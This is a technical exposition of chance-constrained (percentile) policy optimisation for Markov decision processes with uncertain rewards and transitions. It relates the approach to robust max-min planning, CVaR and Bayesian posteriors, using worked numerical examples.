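# Chance-constrained policy optimisation for Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards and transitions, and how it relates to worst-case robustness

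## Planning when the model itself is uncertain

Chance-constrained policy optimisation is a way of choosing how to act in a sequential decision problem whose rewards or transition probabilities are not known exactly. The planner has a probability distribution over these values, usually based on past data, and looks for a plan that performs well except with a small probability, epsilon. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor set out the problem in a 2007 conference paper and a longer 2010 article in *Operations Research*. If epsilon shrinks to zero, the plan has to perform well under every value the distribution allows, and the problem becomes one of worst-case, or robust, optimisation.

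### Markov decision processes

The decision problem here is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that operations researchers have used since around 1950, at first mostly to manage inventories. A system occupies one of finitely many states. In each period the planner picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The expected immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, the probability of then moving to state $s'$ is $P(s,a,s')$, and the starting state has distribution $p_0$. A reward received $t$ periods from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

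A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy $\pi$ looks only at the current state and applies the same (possibly randomised) choice there every time. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

A policy's expected return is an average over all possible trajectories, so it is a single number once the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed.

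*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example with three states. From the start state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one. The other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Always taking the first action gives an expected discounted return of $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $4.74\,p$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is $0.9$.

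When the planner knows the model, dynamic programming solves the problem. Let $v(s)$ be the best return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

Value iteration starts from any guess for $v$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

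A second route goes through the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The return is then just $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Occupancy measures are non-negative and obey one linear flow constraint for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a).$$

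The left side is the discounted time the system spends in $s'$, and the right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, the start state accounts for 5.26 units of discounted time, and the good and bad states share the other 4.74 in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. Conversely, any non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies the constraints comes from a stationary policy, which plays $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\mu$ over all actions in $s$. Planning in a known MDP is therefore a linear programme.

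The occupancy measure also shows why unknown rewards and unknown transitions pose different problems. If only the rewards are unknown, the flow constraints are fixed and the return is a weighted sum of the rewards. If the transitions are unknown, they appear in the constraints, so the set of achievable occupancy measures depends on them. For a fixed policy, the return then depends on the transitions through a matrix inverse, $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$, where $P_\pi$ contains the state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$. Grand-Clément accordingly treats uncertain rewards as the somewhat easier case.

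### Estimates and posteriors

In practice, the planner estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from data. It averages the observed rewards for each state-action pair and estimates the probability of moving from $(s,a)$ to $s'$ as the fraction of visits to $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$. If the planner then solves the MDP using these estimates, the resulting policy may do well under the estimated transition probabilities but much worse under others, even ones close to the estimates.

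Suppose the planner in the three-state example has tried the first action ten times and reached the good state six times. The planner estimates $p$ as 0.6 and so plans always to take the first action, with a predicted return of 2.84 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the true $p$ is 0.45, the plan's return is 2.13, and the other action would have returned 2.61. A planner who maximises over many policies tends to choose one whose return is overestimated, so the actual return is below the prediction more often than above it.

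Bayesian methods retain the uncertainty about the parameters after estimation. The prior is the planner's probability distribution over the unknown parameters before seeing the data, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data by Bayes' rule. The usual prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) also uses it. It is convenient because the posterior is then also Dirichlet, with the observed transition counts added to the prior's parameters. In the example, a uniform prior on $p$ and six successes in ten give a posterior with mean 0.58 and standard deviation 0.14. There is still a 27% probability that $p$ is below one half, in which case the plan uses the wrong action. These results depend on the prior, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues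 acknowledge that the need for a correct prior is an often-mentioned limitation of Bayesian reinforcement learning.

### Uncertainty about the model, and luck along a run

Even a planner who knew $p$ exactly could not predict the reward from a single run. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use two experiments to distinguish this randomness from uncertainty about the parameters. The three-state example can illustrate both experiments with numbers.

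In one experiment, we fix $p=0.6$ and run the always-first-action policy many times. The discounted totals scatter around 2.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.75, purely because the transitions are random. In the other, we repeatedly draw a value of $p$ from the posterior, run the policy many times under that value, and record the average. The averages scatter around 2.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.65. Averaging has removed the randomness of the transitions, so they differ only because $p$ differs between draws. Narrowing that spread in advance would require better knowledge of $p$, not more runs under the same value.

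Delage and Mannor study planning when the model's parameters are uncertain. Their planner wants protection against parameters that are worse than hoped, but is indifferent to luck within a run. Their objective, the percentile criterion, therefore averages over that luck by using the expected return, and applies the probability only to the parameters. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, a 2011 paper by Xu and Mannor on randomness within a run, illustrates the criterion with a large number of identical machines that all share the same unknown parameters. The criterion then concerns the probability that the machines' average reward reaches a target.

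Xu and Mannor's own problem is closer to that of someone driving to the airport. The driver knows how travel times on each road vary, will make the trip once, and cares far more about catching the plane than about the average journey time. With a known model and a random total reward $X_\pi$, the planner maximises $\Pr(X_\pi\ge V)$ for a target $V$. Good policies for this goal have to track the reward accumulated so far. Suppose a process first gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chances, then offers a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble on +1 or −2, again with equal chances, and the target is a total of at least 0. Always taking the sure option or always gambling succeeds half the time, while gambling only after a loss succeeds three quarters of the time.

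Xu and Mannor prove that this problem is NP-hard. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. NP-hardness applies to the problem in general, so particular families of instances may still be easy.

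The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which asks whether items of total value at least $V$ can be packed without exceeding a weight limit $W$. Each item becomes a state where the planner may skip it or take it. Taking item $i$, which has weight $w_i$, earns a reward equal to its value, but the process continues only with probability $2^{-w_i}$ and otherwise moves to a state with a ruinous penalty. The probability of avoiding that penalty altogether is 2 to the power of minus the total weight of the items taken. A policy can therefore earn a reward of at least $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. Xu and Mannor do give an algorithm, which adds the reward accumulated so far to the state, but for integer rewards its running time grows with the size of the rewards, not just their number of digits.

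They also study a version that maximises expected reward subject to a minimum probability of reaching the target, and call it a chance-constrained MDP. The name has stuck to this kind of problem, which invites confusion. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require the accumulated discounted cost of a trajectory to stay within a budget $d$:

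$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a probability over runs and does not account for uncertainty about the transitions, which are also unknown in this setting. To handle that uncertainty, the learner samples next states, builds a confidence set around each estimated row of transition probabilities, and computes the probability of exceeding the budget under the least favourable row in each set. A separate confidence level covers the possibility that the samples were unrepresentative.

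The distinction also matters for computation. Lu and Yi point out that an expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but the probability that one trajectory overspends is not, so their method has to include the remaining budget in the state. In Delage and Mannor's problem, the quantity inside the probability is an ordinary return, which is still linear in the occupancy measure for each fixed model, and the difficulty comes from having many possible models at once.

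### Chance-constrained programming and robust MDPs

Two older lines of work meet in this problem. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959. An ordinary optimisation problem asks for a decision $x$ that satisfies constraints $g(x,\xi)\le 0$ with known data $\xi$. If $\xi$ is random, insisting on the constraint for every possible value can be very expensive or plainly impossible: a producer facing unbounded demand can never promise to meet all of it. Charnes and Cooper asked only that

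$$\Pr\big(g(x,\xi)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

In 1965, Miller and Wagner extended the idea to joint constraints, where a single probability covers several requirements all holding at once. Most of this literature dealt with one-time decisions. In their 2011 survey of earlier work, Xu and Mannor found only two notable exceptions for MDPs, one of which was Delage and Mannor's article.

The other line dispenses with probabilities over the parameters. A robust MDP starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition probabilities, for instance all those within some distance of the estimate, and solves the max-min problem

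$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

Worst-case robustness can be seen as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent, usually called "nature", then picks the worst transitions in the set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, but the field grew quickly only from the mid-2000s, with 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

For an arbitrary set $\mathcal{P}$, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this, adapting an argument from Joel Goh and colleagues, by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a round trip that visits each of its $n$ nodes exactly once. Each node becomes a state, the reward is 1 for every visit to the starting node and 0 elsewhere, and the planner has no choices. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains all transition probabilities along existing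 links for which the probabilities into each node, like those out of it, add up to one. The return is lowest when visits to the starting node are as far apart as possible. Because the probabilities into each node add up to one, the average time between visits cannot exceed $n$ periods, and the worst-case return falls to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the round trip exists.

### Rectangular sets

A restriction on the shape of $\mathcal{P}$, called rectangularity, makes robust MDPs tractable. A set is rectangular by state if the transition probabilities out of one state place no limits on those out of any other, so that $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of sets $\mathcal{P}_s$, one for each state. It is rectangular by state-action pair if the probabilities for different actions in the same state also place no limits on each other.

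In the three-state example, suppose $p$ lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Only the start state has uncertain transitions, so the uncertainty set is rectangular by state. It is not rectangular by state-action pair, because the same $p$ governs both actions. Tossing a fair coin between the actions reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, and guarantees a return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the two actions' probabilities can instead vary separately, each over its own range, the best guarantee falls to 1.89, which always taking the first action attains.

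Dynamic programming works on rectangular sets because the Bellman equation for state $s$ involves only the transitions out of $s$. Nature can minimise at each state separately, and the product form ensures that the separate minimisers fit together into a single member of $\mathcal{P}$. For a fixed stationary policy, nature is in effect solving an MDP of its own, with the sets $\mathcal{P}_s$ as its actions and the planner's losses as its rewards. Putting the planner's choice back in gives the robust Bellman equation

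$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

Repeated updates converge at the same rate $\gamma$ as in the ordinary case, but each pass now requires solving a small max-min problem for every state. With rectangularity by state-action pair, this reduces to finding the worst transitions for each action and then choosing the action whose worst case is best. The resulting policy needs no randomisation, whereas rectangularity by state alone may require it, as in the coin toss above.

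Without rectangularity, the minimisers found separately for each state can be incompatible. If one unknown $p$ governs two states, the worst value of $p$ might be 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. The state-by-state calculation uses both values, but no model in the set has both, so the result is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

To guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal, the uncertainty set should be closed and convex as well as rectangular by state. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, for example, a policy that tries an action once, sees where it leads and then sticks with whichever action works guarantees a value of 4.29, whereas the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. If $p$ can also take any value in between, learning no longer has an advantage, because nature can choose $p=\tfrac12$, where both actions are equally good.

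If the transitions out of different states are independent under the posterior, then its support (the smallest closed set of parameter values with probability one) is rectangular. The robust Bellman equation can therefore be used to find the worst case over that support. It can't be used in the same way for a chance constraint, because epsilon is a single allowance for the whole model and there is no general way to divide it among the states in advance.

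## The chance-constrained problem and its worst-case limit

Delage and Mannor apply epsilon to the return of the policy as a whole. Let $\theta=(r,P)$ stand for the unknown rewards and transition probabilities, and let $R(\pi,\theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ when the parameters equal $\theta$. The planner solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y\in\mathbb{R}}\ y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr_\theta\big(R(\pi,\theta)\ge y\big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon .$$

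The planner chooses a policy $\pi$ from the set $\Pi$ of stationary policies and a number $y$, the guaranteed level. The probability is over $\theta$ alone, usually under the posterior. The planner will accept falling short of $y$ with probability at most $\epsilon$.

In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor (2007) presented this percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain MDP. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that the problem can be solved efficiently under some forms of uncertainty but is highly intractable under others.

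As Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) stress in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, the planner chooses $\pi$ before learning $\theta$ and keeps it whatever the value of $\theta$. The constraint therefore applies to the returns of one policy across many models, and those returns can be far below the best return available in each model.

The parameters also stay the same for the whole run. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a model in which the transition probabilities are redrawn every period. In its example, a process yields a reward of 1 per period until it ends, and it survives each period with probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1. The worst-case return is 1 in both models, but at $\gamma=0.9$ the average return is 2.56 if $X$ is drawn once and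 only 1.82 if it is redrawn every period, because a high $X$ then does not last.

### An example that can be solved by hand

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) uses an MDP with a single uncertain move. One action leads from the start to one of three end states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 for the move. The three probabilities have a Dirichlet(10,10,1) distribution, with means of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. A planner could reach this posterior by starting from a uniform prior, Dirichlet(1,1,1), and seeing each good outcome nine times and the bad one never. To add a choice, suppose there is also a safe action with a certain reward of 0.1.

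Only the probability $p$ of the bad outcome matters, since the good outcomes pay the same. The risky action returns $0.25(1-p)-p=0.25-1.25p$. Under the Dirichlet distribution, $p$ has a Beta(1,20) distribution, for which $\Pr(p>x)=(1-x)^{20}$. The return falls below $y$ exactly when $p$ exceeds $x=(0.25-y)/1.25$. Setting $(1-x)^{20}=\epsilon$ gives the highest level the risky action can guarantee:

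$$y_\epsilon=0.25-1.25\,\big(1-\epsilon^{1/20}\big).$$

| Epsilon | Guaranteed level, risky action | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.207 | risky |
| 0.2 | 0.153 | risky |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | safe |
| 0.01 | −0.007 | safe |
| 0 | −1 | safe |

The choice changes when $y_\epsilon=0.1$, which happens at $\epsilon=0.88^{20}\approx 0.078$. Randomising between the two actions doesn't help, because the guaranteed level of a mixture is the same weighted average of the two actions' levels. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) reuses the risky action and reports a level of 0.17 at $\epsilon=0.2$, somewhat above the exact value of 0.153.

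### The criterion as a quantile

For a fixed policy, the largest $y$ that satisfies the constraint is

$$y_\epsilon(\pi)=\sup\big\{y:\ \Pr_\theta(R(\pi,\theta)\ge y)\ge 1-\epsilon\big\},$$

which is the epsilon-quantile of the policy's return. The planner's problem is to find the policy with the highest such quantile. In finance, the same quantity goes by the name of value-at-risk, though Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the term usually refers to luck within a known model.

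At epsilon 0.5 the criterion is the median return. The risky action's median is 0.207, higher than its mean of 0.190, because a few models with a large $p$ pull the mean down. When epsilon exceeds 0.5, the planner maximises a level that the return is more likely to miss than reach. Behzadian and colleagues call that range risk-seeking and exclude it. As epsilon approaches 1, the risky action's level approaches 0.25, its return under the most favourable model.

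When only finitely many models are possible, the largest $y$ the constraint allows can differ from value-at-risk under some definitions. Suppose a policy returns 0 under one of two equally likely models and 1 under the other. At epsilon 0.5 the constraint allows $y=1$, because the return reaches 1 with probability exactly one half. Some definitions of value-at-risk take the lower end of the range of medians and give 0. The difference disappears if the return has a continuous distribution without gaps, as in the example.

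Meraklı and Küçükyavuz write the problem in terms of costs. They minimise $y$ subject to the expected total cost being at most $y$ with probability at least $\alpha$, so their $\alpha$ is $1-\epsilon$. They apply this to stocking relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a famine or a war, where demand, donations and shelf lives are hard to estimate. The optimal $y$ is then the smallest budget that covers the expected costs under all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the possible parameters.

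### Fixing the level and maximising the probability

A planner may already know what return is needed. The natural problem is then the twin of the percentile criterion, which fixes $y$ and maximises the probability of reaching it:

$$q(y)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \Pr_\theta\big(R(\pi,\theta)\ge y\big).$$

In the example, the safe action reaches any target up to 0.1 with certainty. It cannot reach a target of 0.15, but the risky action does if $p\le 0.08$, which has probability $1-0.92^{20}$, or about 0.81. When the target rises just above 0.1, the highest probability of reaching it drops from 1 to about 0.92.

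The original problem can be solved by solving the twin problem for several targets. Raising $y$ can only lower $q(y)$, and the best guaranteed level at $\epsilon$ is the largest $y$ for which $q(y)$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. The planner can find it by bisection, raising the target if the best probability is at least $1-\epsilon$ and lowering it otherwise. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses this approach for randomness within a run, replacing a value-at-risk problem with a series of probability-maximising ones. When the parameters are uncertain, the approach does not make the problem easier, since each step can be as hard as the original problem.

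### Deriving the worst-case limit

At epsilon zero the constraint becomes $\Pr_\theta(R(\pi,\theta)\ge y)=1$. Let $\Theta$ be the support of the distribution of $\theta$. If the return is continuous in $\theta$, it has to reach $y$ at every point of $\Theta$. Suppose it were below $y$ at some point $\theta_0$ in the support. By continuity it would also be below $y$ throughout a small neighbourhood of $\theta_0$, and every neighbourhood of a point in the support has positive probability. The return would then fall short of $y$ with positive probability, which contradicts the constraint. Conversely, a policy that reaches $y$ everywhere on $\Theta$ reaches it with probability one. The problem is therefore

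$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\ R(\pi,\theta),$$

and if $\Theta$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded, some $\theta$ attains the infimum and we have the max-min problem of robust optimisation, with the support as its uncertainty set.

The return of a stationary policy $\pi$ in a finite discounted MDP is $p_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $r_\pi$ is the vector of expected rewards under $\pi$. This return is continuous in the rewards and transition probabilities because the inverse exists and varies continuously with $P_\pi$ for every $\gamma<1$. For a random quantity without this continuity, the worst case should be defined as the essential infimum, the largest number that the quantity has zero probability of falling below. Unlike the ordinary infimum over the support, the essential infimum is unaffected by a low return at a single point of probability zero. Benyamine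 and colleagues use the essential infimum to define robust MDPs, and the percentile criterion replaces it with a quantile.

The argument so far covers only $\epsilon = 0$. It remains to show that the optimal level $y^*(\epsilon)$ converges to $y^*(0)$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the constraint harder to satisfy, so $y^*(\epsilon)$ cannot rise as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and it never falls below $y^*(0)$. For a fixed policy, convergence is immediate because any level above the policy's worst case has a positive probability of being missed and becomes infeasible once $\epsilon$ is smaller than that probability.

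However, the planner can change policy as $\epsilon$ changes, which could in principle keep the optimal level above the worst case as $\epsilon$ approaches 0. Suppose there are infinitely many policies, and policy $n$ returns 0 with probability $1/n$ and 1 otherwise. Each has a worst case of 0. But for any positive $\epsilon$, the planner can choose an $n$ larger than $1/\epsilon$ and get a return of 1 with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The optimal level is therefore 1 for every positive $\epsilon$ but 0 at $\epsilon = 0$.

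Compactness of the policy set rules this out. Suppose that $y^*(\epsilon)$ stayed above some level $c>y^*(0)$ for every $\epsilon>0$. Take a sequence of epsilons shrinking to zero, with policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ that each guarantee $c$ at their own epsilon. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy $\bar\pi$. Since $c$ exceeds the best worst case, there is a $\theta_0$ in the support with $R(\bar\pi,\theta_0)<c$. The return is continuous in the policy and the parameters together, so all policies close enough to $\bar\pi$ return less than $c$ on a common neighbourhood of $\theta_0$. This neighbourhood has a fixed positive probability because $\theta_0$ is in the support. Once epsilon is smaller than that probability, policies in the subsequence that are close enough to $\bar\pi$ cannot guarantee $c$, which is a contradiction.

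The stationary policies of a finite MDP form a compact set, because each is a list of probability vectors, one per state. If rewards are bounded by $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, returns are bounded by $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit is finite.

In the example, $y^*(\epsilon)$ is the larger of 0.1 and $-1+1.25\,\epsilon^{1/20}$. As epsilon decreases, it falls from 0.207 at epsilon 0.5 to 0.1 at epsilon 0.078 and stays there, since the safe action is also the max-min choice. The risky action on its own approaches its worst case of −1 slowly. Halving its distance from −1 requires dividing epsilon by $2^{20}$, about a million. Even with one chance in a million of falling short, it guarantees −0.37. A worst-case analysis of this action therefore mostly reflects models that the planner considers almost impossible.

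Dynamic programming can solve the problem when epsilon is zero, but Benyamine and colleagues prove that it does not extend to positive epsilon in general. They consider criteria that depend only on the distribution of the return and never rate one policy below another if it returns at least as much under every model. Among these criteria, a Bellman equation can hold in general only for the worst case, the best case and the mean, and so not for the quantile that the problem optimises when epsilon is positive.

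### When the worst case carries no information

The max-min problem is well defined, but for the distributions that planners most often use it can be close to worthless.

If a policy's return is Gaussian, it has no finite worst case, because a Gaussian distribution gives positive probability to every interval. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the policy's guaranteed level is about $m-1.64s$ at epsilon 0.05, $m-2.33s$ at 0.01 and $m-4.75s$ at one in a million, and it keeps falling without limit as epsilon approaches zero. If this is true of every policy, the max-min problem gives no basis for choosing between them, even though Delage and Mannor could efficiently solve the percentile problem with Gaussian rewards. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, conclude that a worst-case analysis of a distribution makes sense only if the distribution has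 bounded support. They add that even then it offers nothing that an uncertainty set would not, because it ignores the probabilities.

A Dirichlet posterior's support is bounded but contains every possible vector of transition probabilities. More data concentrate the distribution without excluding any of these vectors. Suppose the planner in the example had seen each good outcome 99 times and the bad one nine times, giving a posterior of Dirichlet(100,100,10). The risky action's mean return would not change, but its guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 would rise from 0.076 to about 0.158, enough to beat the safe action. Its worst case would still be −1. For this reason, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the max-min criterion useless with a Dirichlet prior.

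That verdict is slightly too strong if the planner knows something about the problem's structure. In the three-state example, tossing a coin between the two actions still guarantees 2.37 when $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. But a worst-case planner would toss the coin whether the first action had succeeded in six of ten trials or in 600 of 1,000. The percentile criterion depends on the data. After six successes in ten, a planner using this criterion commits to the first action only if epsilon is at least 0.27, the posterior probability that it is the worse one. After 600 in 1,000, the planner would commit to it at any ordinary epsilon.

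A planner who wants to keep the max-min form therefore has to replace the support with a smaller uncertainty set that leaves out the implausible models. A positive epsilon leaves them out without the planner having to identify them in advance.

### Losses beyond the guaranteed level

In exchange, the planner has no guarantee for the remaining probability epsilon. At epsilon 0.2, the risky action has a guaranteed level of 0.153, but in the other fifth of the distribution its return can be as low as −1. In this example, the return is below the safe action's 0.1 with probability only 7.8%, and negative with probability 1.2%. The criterion does not ensure that losses are limited in this way, because lowering returns that are already below the quantile does not change the quantile.

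Suppose a third action returns 0.12 under 95% of the possible models and −100 under the rest. Its guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 is 0.12, so the percentile criterion ranks it above both the safe action and the risky one, though its mean is about −4.9. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) list three shortcomings of the criterion: it ignores the size of losses in the tail, as in this example; it ignores mean performance, even when choosing between policies with equal quantiles; and it is not convex, which makes it hard to analyse and optimise.

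Chen and Bowling raise the related problem that value-at-risk is not subadditive, so the combined risk of two projects can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent projects each lose 1 with probability 4% and otherwise break even. At epsilon 0.05, each project alone has a guaranteed level of 0. Together they lose at least 1 with probability 7.8%, so their joint level is −1. A planner who checked each project separately would see no risk and approve both.

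The usual reply is to average over the tail. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst epsilon fraction of models. An equivalent definition also covers distributions with ties:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)=\max_{b\in\mathbb{R}}\ \Big\{\,b-\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(b-R(\pi,\theta),\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The epsilon-quantile is a maximising choice of $b$, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. In the example at epsilon 0.05, the worst models are those with $1-p$ below 0.861. Their average $1-p$ is $20/21$ of 0.861, or 0.820, so the CVaR of the risky action is $-1+1.25\times0.820$, about 0.025, compared with a quantile of 0.076. The third action, with its loss of 100, has a CVaR of −100.

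CVaR never exceeds the quantile at the same epsilon, so a policy with a CVaR of at least $y$ also satisfies Delage and Mannor's constraint at level $y$. Both criteria approach the worst case over the support as epsilon goes to zero. At epsilon 1, CVaR is the mean return, while the quantile is the best case.

This protection makes the planner more cautious. In the example, a planner using CVaR takes the safe action at every epsilon below about 0.21, compared with 0.078 for the quantile. At epsilon 0.2, it gives up a mean return of 0.190 for a sure 0.1. The CVaR value is also harder to explain to whoever has to rely on it, since "the average over the worst 5% of models is 0.025" is harder to interpret than "the return is at least 0.076 with probability 95%". Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik reduce the caution by maximising a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights and epsilon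 0.05, the risky action scores 0.108 and is again the better choice.

Whether CVaR is easier to compute depends on what is uncertain. Chen and Bowling describe it as tractable. They consider criteria that average a policy's quantiles with different weights. Putting all the weight at one quantile gives the percentile criterion, putting it all at zero gives the worst case, and weighting the quantiles equally up to epsilon gives CVaR. They prove that an efficient approximation exists if the weights vary smoothly enough and never increase towards the better quantiles. The percentile criterion fails this condition because all its weight is at epsilon and none is on the quantiles below. Their method draws $N$ models at random, finds the $k$ that are worst for the current policy, and improves the policy against one of those.

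For uncertain rewards, the running time is polynomial in the length of the problem. This is consistent with the return being linear in the occupancy measure when the transitions are known. CVaR is then a concave function of that measure, and maximising a concave function over linear constraints is a standard task. With uncertain transitions, Chen and Bowling's guarantee is polynomial only for a fixed number of periods. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain, the best policy may then depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially.

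Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik study stationary policies over an infinite horizon with uncertain transitions. They show that the best policy may need to be randomised, and that their family of weighted criteria is NP-hard to optimise. Their proof uses a special case, the average return over models, which is already NP-hard to optimise. It therefore does not establish how hard CVaR is to optimise at a given epsilon, which Benyamine and colleagues still list as unknown in 2026. On present evidence, CVaR is preferable to a quantile mainly because of how it treats large losses, and it has a clear computational advantage only when the transitions are known.

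### Dependence on the prior

These probabilities all come from the posterior, so they depend partly on the prior. If the true parameters are drawn from the prior, the guarantee holds even though the planner chose the policy after seeing the data. The posterior already accounts for the data, so the chosen policy also has at most an epsilon probability of falling short.

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik prove a similar result for averages. If a planner maximises the mean return over the posterior, the true return equals the predicted return on average across many problems and data sets. If the objective also puts weight on CVaR, the true return is on average at least as high as predicted. They tested the result on small MDPs with five states and three actions, drawing the true transitions from a uniform Dirichlet prior and generating 100 observations for each data set. Plans based on the observed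 frequencies consistently returned less than predicted, and plans based on the posterior mean of the transition probabilities did only slightly better. Averaging the return over the posterior removed the bias. However, the true models in this test came from a known prior, and planners in practice cannot count on having one.

The Dirichlet(10,10,1) example is sensitive to the prior because the bad outcome never occurred in the data, so the final 1 comes entirely from the uniform prior. With that prior, the guaranteed level at epsilon 0.05 is 0.076, and the planner takes the safe action. With the same nine, nine and zero observations, Dirichlet(½,½,½), another common default, gives 0.128, and the planner takes the risky action. Dirichlet(2,2,2) gives 0.012. None of these priors is obviously unreasonable, and the observations give no basis for choosing between them.

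Lobo, Zick and colleagues assume for their large-sample results that the planner observes every state and action infinitely often in the limit and that the prior's influence vanishes. Under mild conditions, the posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on the usual estimate. The assumption helps least with rare, costly outcomes and rarely tried actions, where a planner most needs the guarantee. Behzadian and colleagues recommend hierarchical priors when observations are scarce. These priors treat the parameters of similar states as related, so data from one state also help estimate the parameters of another. The planner then has to justify an assumption about which states are similar.

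Another option is to consider a set of distributions rather than rely on one. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that the planner can specify nested sets for the parameters, each with a confidence level, and they allow every distribution consistent with those sets and levels.

### Choosing epsilon

No theorem determines the right value of epsilon. Behzadian and colleagues describe small values such as 0.05 as common practice, and say they give a meaningful guarantee without too much caution. Sometimes the application sets the value. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give the example of service industries, where a firm may already have promised to meet its target in, say, 95% of cases, which makes epsilon 0.05.

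Without such a promise, it makes sense to solve the problem for a range of values and see where the policy changes. In the example, the only threshold that matters is 0.078. A planner who has settled on a value between 0.1 and 0.3 need not be more precise, because the risky action is best throughout that range. A planner hesitating between 0.05 and 0.1 does need to decide, because those values lie on either side of the threshold. Since the threshold depends on the prior, it would be unwise to base that choice on the second decimal place.

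The choice of epsilon also depends on the number of decisions. A planner who applies epsilon 0.05 to twenty independent problems may fall short in one of them on average, and the probability of at least one shortfall can be as high as 64%. If a single failure would ruin the whole enterprise, the planner needs a much smaller epsilon for each problem. The answer then depends more on the tail of the posterior, which the data constrain least.

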